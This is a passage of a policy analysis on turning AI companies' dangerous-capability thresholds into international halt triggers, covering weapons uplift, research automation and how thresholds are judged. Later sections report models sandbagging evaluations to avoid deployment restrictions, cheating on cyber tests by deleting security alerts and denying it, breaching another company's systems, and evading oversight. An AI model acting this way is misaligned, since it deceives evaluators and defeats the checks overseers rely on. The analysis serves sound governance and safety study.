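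The degree of uplift is still described by a single word, "substantial" or "meaningful", which is no less precise than the companies' "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficient". Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that such phrases leave too much room for interpretation once models can pass the easy tests. His own example gave figures for money, time and the chance of success, and was much more specific than anything in the companies' published thresholds.

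Less was lost for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's thresholds did not specify a particular attacker. The Beijing text keeps the idea of a system acting alone but drops the requirement that its targets be well defended. One of the Global Call's examples does refer to hardened infrastructure. Another is a model that exploits flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so a model could stop meeting that condition simply because defenders got faster.

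### A model that helps a trained biologist

Suppose a new model can work out why experiments failed and suggest corrections. With its help, a virologist with a doctorate and years of laboratory experience can produce a known, dangerous virus in six months instead of two years. A novice using the same model still fails because its instructions assume skills the novice lacks.

This model meets neither of OpenAI's biological levels. It does not reach High because it cannot help a novice, and it does not reach Critical because the virus is not new and the virologist does the laboratory work. OpenAI would apparently put it in the lowest tier of its legal document, which includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts" as well as models that offer little more than a search engine. The tier's examples include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance, which are close to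 the help the virologist gets.

The model does not cross Anthropic's thresholds either, because it doesn't help people with a basic technical background or replace a leading specialist in making a new weapon. Google DeepMind's thresholds could apply, because a virologist on an ordinary budget is presumably a low to medium resourced actor. Whether they do would depend on how much extra harm the company expected, which would depend on how many virologists might attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. If the expected harm was significant but not severe, the model would reach only the tracked level. Google DeepMind does not describe its reference scenarios in the framework, so an outsider cannot work out which level the model would reach, if any.

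A red line on "assisting weapon development" would cover the model because the wording doesn't limit who receives the help. It would also cover a model that only found the right papers for the virologist. The Beijing statement covers only substantial help, which would exclude trivial cases, but saving eighteen months would probably count. The Seoul wording would probably cover the model if it could help a virologist in a terrorist group, but not if it could help only people who worked for a government.

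A halt trigger with the broad wording could therefore stop training everywhere because of a model that was below every weapons threshold at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer's government could cite the company's finding that the model had crossed no threshold, while other governments cited the treaty. A broad rule would also catch many useful models, since the skills needed to grow a virus are also needed to develop a vaccine. But leaving trained people out altogether would be unwise, because they start much closer to a working weapon than novices do. A treaty could set a separate threshold for them, with its own baseline and a stated amount of uplift.

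If the model instead helped the virologist create a new virus as dangerous as smallpox, it would go straight from OpenAI's lowest tier to Critical without helping a novice, and OpenAI's halt clause would apply. Anthropic's upper threshold would still require the model to replace a world-leading specialist through the whole process, for a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19.

### Why the baseline needs a date

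If a threshold measures uplift against the tools already available, the starting point rises every time a company releases a better model. In an invented example, a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1 percent chance of making a known biological weapon, and a model crosses the threshold if it adds at least 5 percentage points.

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over what was already available |
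|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| B | 7% | 6 points | 3 points |
| C | 10% | 9 points | 3 points |
| D | 13% | 12 points | 3 points |

Model B crosses the threshold if uplift is measured against 2021, but no model crosses it if each is measured against its predecessor, even though the novice's chance of success has risen thirteenfold by model D. With the predecessor as the baseline, the next model would need to raise that chance to 9 percent to cross the threshold after the release of A, and to 15 percent after C. A developer could also stay below the threshold by releasing improvements in smaller steps. A treaty can prevent this by writing a fixed baseline date into the definition of uplift.

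The companies' thresholds mostly avoid a moving baseline, but their starting points differ. Karnofsky records that in 2023 Anthropic compared its models with "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks. It was unclear whether "today" would move. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Help that GPT-4 could already give that year therefore counts as uplift from OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but not from Anthropic's. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. This excludes earlier chatbots from the baseline, but other tools, such as laboratory equipment, can still improve and slowly raise it.

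Any baseline set in the past becomes harder to use over time. Testers in 2030 would have to establish what a novice could have done in 2021, even though most of their recruits would be used to working with AI. Treaty parties could make this easier by recording the permitted tools, and the results people achieve with them, when they fix the date.

Developers can also bring back a moving baseline after a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it judges a release, and may lower its recommended security level because of them. Anthropic also makes comparisons with competitors, but it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate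 oversight body, must approve the risk report. A treaty with a fixed date in its trigger could still fail if its rules on exceptions or resuming training allowed each developer to justify proceeding by citing the others.

A moving baseline is defensible when a single company decides about a single release, but it is much harder to defend in a treaty that covers every developer, because the parties care about the total risk. A fixed date also creates a problem once people have copies of a model above the threshold, because a halt cannot take those copies back and every later model with the same ability would also meet the trigger. The parties would need to decide in advance whether training could ever resume in that situation, and perhaps set a higher level for further increases.

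Cyberattack thresholds need a different approach, because "hardened" targets may become better defended. A model that could break into them in 2026 might fail in 2028, and it would be less dangerous if defences had improved everywhere. Treaty parties could therefore update the test targets on a fixed schedule, while keeping the date for measuring help to human attackers unchanged.

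## AI research automation and loss-of-control thresholds compared

Of the thresholds in the three company frameworks, AI research automation comes closest to a top-level threshold for losing control of AI. The danger begins inside the company, when AI takes over the work of developing AI and progress speeds up, so it can arise without a terrorist or hacker. OpenAI argues that a major acceleration could produce new risks faster than its oversight can find and deal with them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself.

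### How much acceleration is too much

The table gives the current wording of the thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model must do or cause | Speed-up | Compared with | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | No figure | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
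| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Be "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | No figure | Human scientists, by implication | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | 5 times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "sustainably for several months" |
| Anthropic, substitution | Be able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" | No figure | Anthropic's own staff | Not stated |
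| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | 2 times | The expected pace and the fastest extended pace, without significant help from AI | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Lead to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No figure | Unspecified earlier years | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same total cost | No figure | Google's own teams | Not stated |

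Either indicator is enough for OpenAI's Critical level, and either condition is enough for Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a model generation. It says a fivefold speed-up would cut the time for such a step to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. Doubling would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

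A doubling of pace crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it meets two more conditions. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has had trouble settling on a definition. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with the lower level set at fully automating entry-level research. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the lower level, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Later that month it rewrote the policy and defined the relevant acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it had to explain that this meant progress in AI's overall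 capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

The latest revision, in July, addressed a case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace stays the same or falls. Anthropic would not consider its acceleration condition met in this case, because the trend might continue. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does so even faster. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

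The July rule could work badly in a treaty. If states' limits on computing power halved the pace of progress while automation doubled it, the measured pace would not change. AI could then be doing most of the research without meeting the acceleration condition, and governments would have to rely on the condition about replacing staff.

Google DeepMind's automation level has a smaller drafting problem. "Any team" could mean every team at Google or just one, and a model might be able to replace a small team working on data quality long before it could replace the team that designs new architectures. "Every team" seems the more likely reading, but a government that wanted an early halt could argue for the other.

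### A laboratory at 2.5 times its earlier pace

The table compares a hypothetical laboratory's progress with the companies' figures. The laboratory has progressed at 2.5 times its earlier pace for three months because AI agents now do much of its research. The comparison assumes that a model generation used to take 20 weeks and that effective scale used to grow ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example.

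| Pace | Time per model generation | Progress in three months, at the earlier pace | Growth in effective scale in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 20 weeks | 3 months' worth | 1.7 times |
| 2 times (Anthropic's figure) | 10 weeks | 6 months' worth | 3 times |
| 2.5 times (the example) | 8 weeks | 7.5 months' worth | 3.9 times |
| 5 times (OpenAI's figure) | 4 weeks | 15 months' worth | 15.6 times |

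The laboratory does not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, because its generations take eight weeks instead of four. It could still be at the Critical level if its agents were superhuman research scientists, but its pace alone would not show that. It would very probably be at the High level.

The laboratory's current pace probably crosses Anthropic's threshold, because it is more than double the earlier pace, automation caused the increase, and Anthropic sets no minimum duration. The trend would also have to point towards further acceleration. But the result depends on what "earlier pace" means. If it was an average, and the laboratory's fastest run of three model generations before AI helped much was 1.5 times that average, the current pace is only about 1.7 times as fast as that run and falls short of the threshold.

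A 2.5-fold increase is almost certainly substantial enough to meet Google DeepMind's acceleration level. Its automation level is not met as long as people still do a necessary part of the work. The same three months would therefore trigger a halt under a treaty based on Google DeepMind's wording, probably under one based on Anthropic's, and not under one based on OpenAI's speed-up figure.

How long a speed-up must last matters as well as its size. A laboratory at OpenAI's fivefold pace would make 15 months of progress in the three months needed to show that the speed-up was lasting, which is a long delay for a halt meant to give governments time. But with no minimum duration, a single lucky discovery might stop training around the world. Anthropic can act earlier because its threshold also covers a doubling that it expects but has not observed. Rival states, however, would find it much harder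 to agree on a forecast.

### Every laboratory as its own yardstick

All three companies measure research automation largely against their own staff and track record. This is practical for a company, which knows both, but the same wording in an international agreement would set different limits for different laboratories.

A treaty that copied the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold could treat a slower laboratory as more dangerous than a faster one. Suppose one laboratory took 20 weeks to produce a model generation in 2024 and now takes eight, while a rival took 50 weeks and now takes ten. The rival has sped up fivefold and would reach the Critical level if it kept this up for several months. The first laboratory has sped up only 2.5 times and would not reach it, even though it still produces new generations sooner. A company founded in 2025 would have no 2024 pace to compare with.

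Thresholds that compare a model with a company's own staff have a similar problem, because the result depends on who the staff are. A model might be able to replace every researcher at a small laboratory that mostly adapts published methods, but not the researchers at Anthropic or Google. If all three used that model, only the small laboratory would meet a condition written like Anthropic's. Reorganising staff could also change the result, since Anthropic counts research scientists and research engineers, and companies assign those job titles themselves.

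Other governments would have difficulty checking any of this. Google DeepMind may use its own progress as evidence, along with tests. It reasons that outsiders could try much harder than its testers to draw out a model's ability to help an attacker, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. On that reasoning, its internal records are among the best evidence available, but a company would be very reluctant to show them to a foreign inspector.

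A common baseline would remove part of the problem. Anthropic's abandoned reference to AI progress from 2018 to 2024 was closer to a common baseline than its current wording, because it described the whole field rather than one company. States could fix a similar period and agree on how to measure progress across all frontier models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements to support collective action, though states would still have to choose the threshold value.

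The choice is becoming urgent. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's figure that AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If their work is of comparable quality, that is more help than the single assistant per researcher in OpenAI's definition of High. But the figure measures labour, not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. The agents might do a lot of routine work while the researchers wait for computing power.

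A halt trigger for AI research automation would also conflict directly with companies' goals. OpenAI does not aim to build biological weapons, but the first of its three main goals includes building an automated AI researcher and keeping people involved in the self-improvement loop. Its Critical level describes fully automated AI research, so a treaty that used that level as a halt trigger would stop OpenAI at about the point where it reached its goal.

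OpenAI has been open to a collective slowdown. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, it raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach recursive self-improvement. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now hopes for a slowdown, and the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit. Research automation may therefore be the threshold on which companies would be most willing to accept an outside rule, if it also bound their competitors.

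### Replication, deception and resistance to oversight

The Beijing scientists put self-replication, power-seeking and deception among their five red lines, but the companies give most of these a lower status than weapons or research automation.

| Behaviour | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | No separate threshold since 2024 | Research category | No separate threshold |
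| Deceiving testers or overseers | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Two research categories | Part of a tracked level |
| Resisting oversight or shutdown | Part of the same threshold | Parts of two research categories | Part of the same tracked level |
| Power-seeking | No separate threshold | Only acquiring resources, as part of replication | No separate threshold |
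| Manipulating the public | No threshold | Outside the Preparedness Framework | Exploratory critical level |

In April 2025, OpenAI divided Model Autonomy, a tracked category that had included replication. Self-improvement remained tracked, while replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long and severely harmful series of actions without human direction, became research categories. These are capabilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track closely. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described several of them as additions to the framework, although replication was already part of it.

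OpenAI's definition of replication is also much narrower than the Beijing scientists', which requires only that a model be able to copy itself without human approval. Under OpenAI's definition, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, all without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Hacking is an obvious way for a model to get more computers to run on, but OpenAI would presumably deal with that under cybersecurity.

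Anthropic set a replication threshold in 2023 and downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in October 2024, so that reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first chose did not justify its next set of protections. This is a fair reason for a company to change a rule, but it is also a warning to treaty drafters, who might have made the published 2023 threshold binding on every state.

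Deception is harder to handle because it can invalidate tests for everything else. OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's ability and propensity to perform differently in tests than under real conditions. If testers cannot overcome this, OpenAI suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. A second category, undermining safeguards, covers a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with the AI models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safety code. If a model with a High or Critical capability shows signs of this, OpenAI wants the case that its safeguards work to hold despite that behavior. Both categories change how OpenAI treats other dangers, but neither triggers a halt by itself.

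Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The danger is sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this danger is currently most relevant inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It expects government systems to become relevant later.

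Usage makes sense as a criterion because a deceptive model with no access to anything important can do little damage. Under a treaty, though, two countries could hold copies of the same model and only one would have crossed the threshold, depending on what its ministries or armed forces had connected the model to. Inspectors would then need to know about military deployments, which states guard closely.

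In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged its separate, exploratory domain for misalignment with research automation. The lowest tier of the combined domain is a tracked level for "stealth" (the ability to get round basic oversight) and "situational awareness" (the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model is running). A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without additional mitigations. The company then assesses the remaining risk periodically, including from internal use, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

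Above that tier, the critical levels in the domain depend entirely on a model's ability to do AI research. A model that could evade much stronger oversight but could not help develop AI would stay at the tracked level. Google DeepMind reasons that misalignment, misuse and wider social risks may become severe once AI can accelerate or automate AI research. That may be right for most models, since the same general skills probably help with both AI research and evading oversight, but this approach uses research ability as a proxy for loss of control. States that copied only the critical levels would have no trigger for a model that escaped oversight without that ability.

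OpenAI's thresholds did not cover one of its own incidents well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's thresholds describe what models can do, so a break-in crosses one only if it reveals a High or Critical capability. OpenAI slowed its training anyway, citing both the breach and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and warned that deception, unauthorised access and cheating on training tasks would pose increasingly serious risks.

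Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on public manipulation. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not meet its definition of severe harm. Its usage rules still ban political manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to address part of the problem but objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category.

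### The trouble with tracking only what can be measured

OpenAI's five criteria for close tracking, which it based partly on Meta's framework, explain most of these choices. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as established areas where the company has "mature evaluations". OpenAI demoted replication and long-range autonomy because their threat models (accounts of how a capability would lead to harm) were not mature enough.

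The criteria can exclude some of the gravest dangers, such as self-replication. A model that had spread copies of itself across the internet would be something new, and people might never manage to delete them all, so replication does well on novelty and irreversibility. It does badly on plausibility and measurability, which depend on how well researchers currently understand the danger. Since a capability has to meet every criterion, poor understanding is enough to keep it off the main list, however bad the outcome might be.

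Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding "key risk areas". His objection is stronger when applied to a halt than to a company's release decisions. Filters and account checks can do a lot to contain a model that gives dangerous biology advice, because the model isn't working against them, but they offer much less protection against a model that can defeat its own safeguards. A halt is most valuable when the alternatives are unreliable, and a treaty limited to well-measured capabilities might not cover that situation.

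The companies' position still has merit. If a treaty banned deceptive models without an agreed test, any government could accuse a rival's laboratory of violations but would have no way to clear its own. Nearly every frontier model can deceive in some sense, so a threshold set at any ability to deceive would already have stopped training everywhere. A threshold set at "dangerous" deception would again require a way to measure it. Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" wording helps by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but meeting that burden may become impossible as models improve.

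The difficulty of measuring a danger is a better reason for not setting a capability level than for leaving the danger out. OpenAI itself covers loss of control and harmful manipulation in its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It also now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That requirement would apply whether or not the model had crossed a capability threshold.

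States could also use incidents as triggers. A confirmed case of a model copying itself out of a laboratory, or breaking into another company's systems without authorisation, would be easier to establish than a general tendency to deceive. Developers would have to keep reliable logs and report what they found, and they would have a strong motive not to, because an honest report could stop everyone's training. An incident trigger would also come too late if the first serious escape could not be reversed, so it could supplement a research-automation threshold but would be a poor replacement for one.

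## How a threshold is judged to have been crossed

Companies have seldom proved that a model has a dangerous capability. More often, they have added safeguards as a precaution after trying and failing to show that it lacks one. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and published much of its evidence in the model's system card, a report on testing that developers issue with a new model.

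### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4

The threshold was Anthropic's lower one for weapons, which at the time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed "ASL-3" protections, including filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for its weights.

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A poor score on a rule-out test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though a good score proves little. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it shows the model has the ability. Rule-in tests are slow and usually involve trials with people, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

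The automated tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1 percent on a difficult virology test, but Anthropic's previous model had already done so, and the test could no longer rule anything out. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17, below Anthropic's mark of 27. In two longer exercises, the model used software tools to work through multi-step virology tasks. Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling the capability out and one above 80 percent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other.

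Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming the model, probing it for dangerous help as an attacker might. They wrote a report instead of grading the model against a pass mark. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

Anthropic also measured uplift directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant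 additional risk.

Opus 4 was therefore only just on the acceptable side of the line. An uplift of 2.8 times would have required a score of 70 percent. Anthropic reported a range of 13 points either side of both averages, and if the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans would have counted as an uplift of 2.9 times.

The upper line is also odd because it may be impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's score would be 125 percent. That score is possible only if the scale goes above 100, and Anthropic did not specify the range.

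All these results depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. Anthropic gave the model search and biology tools, studied its failures, and rewrote prompts to avoid them. It also tested versions without safeguards where it could, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

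The last step before a judgement is to apply a safety margin. Anthropic required the stronger protections if a model had crossed the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Google DeepMind uses an alert that goes off before a model reaches a critical level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off the cyberattack alert in spring 2025. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

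Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for the next level up but not for ASL-3, so it applied the ASL-3 protections while it continued testing. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the launch as the first real test of the company's policy. Anthropic relied on judgement at least as much as on the scores. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same family, also scored between 50 and 80 percent on both virology exercises, but Anthropic left it at the lower standard because its other results were weaker.

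Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, thought Anthropic's caution was largely justified, even though they did not think the tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Both views are reasonable, because the tests gave grounds for suspecting this but were too limited to confirm it or rule it out.

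### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the model High for biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single one looked important.

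The evidence was mixed here too. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on a sample of virology questions. Seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards, thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The clearest uplift was therefore for trained people, whom OpenAI's High threshold does not cover.

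Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told users that the company lacked definitive evidence, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, OpenAI kept the precautionary rating for GPT-5.

OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyberattacks in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary threshold", or warning score, on each test.

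According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three tests. It improved most in simulated networks, completing 80 percent of the attack scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model on more realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none.

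OpenAI rated the model High because the company could not rule out that it had the capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was firmer in public, describing it as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Under a treaty, whether training stopped could depend on whether a capability had to be confirmed or merely could not be ruled out.

In March OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). It used the same reasoning in August, when it first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level.

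### Anthropic's second thoughts

In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had expected that crossing a threshold would give it convincing evidence to show other companies and governments when asking them to act as well. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that it was high.

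Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a treaty on these thresholds, because a treaty would need them to be persuasive, and the company that has used them longest found that they were not.

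Anthropic has since put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This may well be better science, but a halt trigger requires a yes-or-no judgment on whether the threshold has been crossed.

### What false alarms would do to a treaty

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a company because a false alarm does it little harm. Anthropic found the ASL-3 protections manageable, and it could relax them if later tests showed that a model did not need them. An unnecessary international halt would do far more harm.

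If a treaty had combined the companies' lower thresholds with this standard, Opus 4 would have triggered a halt to training in every member state in May 2025. ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex would each have been grounds for another halt over the following nine months. None of these models would have triggered a halt under a treaty that required proof that a threshold had been crossed.

A fairly accurate test can still be too unreliable to trigger an international halt. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and eight developers each submit a safe model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight models pass is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. The treaty would therefore have a 57 percent chance of halting training because of at least one false alarm.

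A flag would also be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. If one model in ten is dangerous, out of 100 models the test flags nine of the ten dangerous ones and nine of the 90 safe ones, so half the flags are wrong. That share depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If half of all models were dangerous, 90 percent of the flags would be right.

A second test would help only if the parties agreed on how to combine the results. The table assumes that the two tests are independent and have the same error rates, and that one model in ten is dangerous.

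| Rule for a halt | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | At least one false alarm among eight safe models | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 90% | 10% | 57% | 50% |
| Either of two tests flags it | 99% | 19% | 81% | 37% |
| Both tests flag it | 81% | 1% | 8% | 90% |

OpenAI's canary thresholds resemble the last row, because a model had to pass every test before the company treated it as High. Anthropic was closer to the middle row with Opus 4, since it acted on worrying results from some tests even though others were reassuring. Requiring both flags makes false alarms rare, but it nearly doubles the share of dangerous models that get through, from 10 to 19 percent. A government that feared a catastrophe more than the loss of an industry would probably prefer the middle row to the last.

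Real errors would be correlated. Anthropic and other developers share the virology test through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If a shared test were flawed, it might flag all eight models at once, and no laboratory would have a correct result to expose the mistake. A second test built on similar questions would also help less than the table suggests. The true error rates are unknown, because measuring them would require models already known to be dangerous or safe.

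Under the "cannot rule out" standard, it also gets harder to clear a model as models improve, because general progress in biology is enough for a model to pass the tests used to rule out dangerous capabilities. Unless new, harder tests are developed, a treaty with this standard would eventually stop almost every frontier model.

### Different tests in different laboratories

Treaty parties would need to compare models from rival companies, and current tests are poorly suited to that. Ho and Berg counted ten biology tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They also noted that results for one company's model on another company's test are rarely available, apart from public question sets on which nearly every model now does well. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell, for example, how o4-mini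 would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

Trials with people are rarer still. In a comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed such a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3. In a later review, the institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or scores. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

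Even one company's results are hard to compare from year to year. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set. The human score that OpenAI compared its models with on a set of 350 virology questions fell from 40 percent in 2025 to 22.1 percent in 2026, perhaps because the company had changed how it scored the answers.

The software used to run a model during testing also affects its scores. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86 percent of the time and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking 100 percent. The older model also did better at finding and exploiting flaws. But Irregular ran the older model in its own testing software and the newer one in OpenAI's, so a government relying on those scores alone might have halted training over the wrong model.

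Outside testers can reduce this problem only if they get access. Ho and Berg argue that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to trust third parties more. But in September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

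In August 2026, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents, given internet access for an evaluation, took action against real people. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A treaty that relied on this institute alone would have gone weeks without results from its most important cyber tests.

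Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether a model has crossed a nuclear weapons threshold. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models but gives the company only high-level results, and foreign governments are unlikely to see more than that.

### Models that recognise a test

There is now evidence that a model might deliberately do badly in a test. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that some models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

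Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, but the behaviour undermines rule-out tests in particular, because evaluators take a poor score on them as reassuring.

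Models can also score too well by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models UK AISI examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key left in a log and used it to delete the security alerts its attack had set off. After OpenAI removed the key, the model failed that scenario. The case is ambiguous because finding the key was a shortcut in the test, but it is also what a capable hacker would do.

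Testers can't correct for both underperformance and cheating by changing the score that counts as crossing a threshold. A lower score would catch more of the dangerous models that underperform, but it could also produce more false alarms from models that cheat. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did and how it reasoned. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would need those records too. A developer might also be tempted to train a model to do badly on the official tests.

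### What joint testing has achieved

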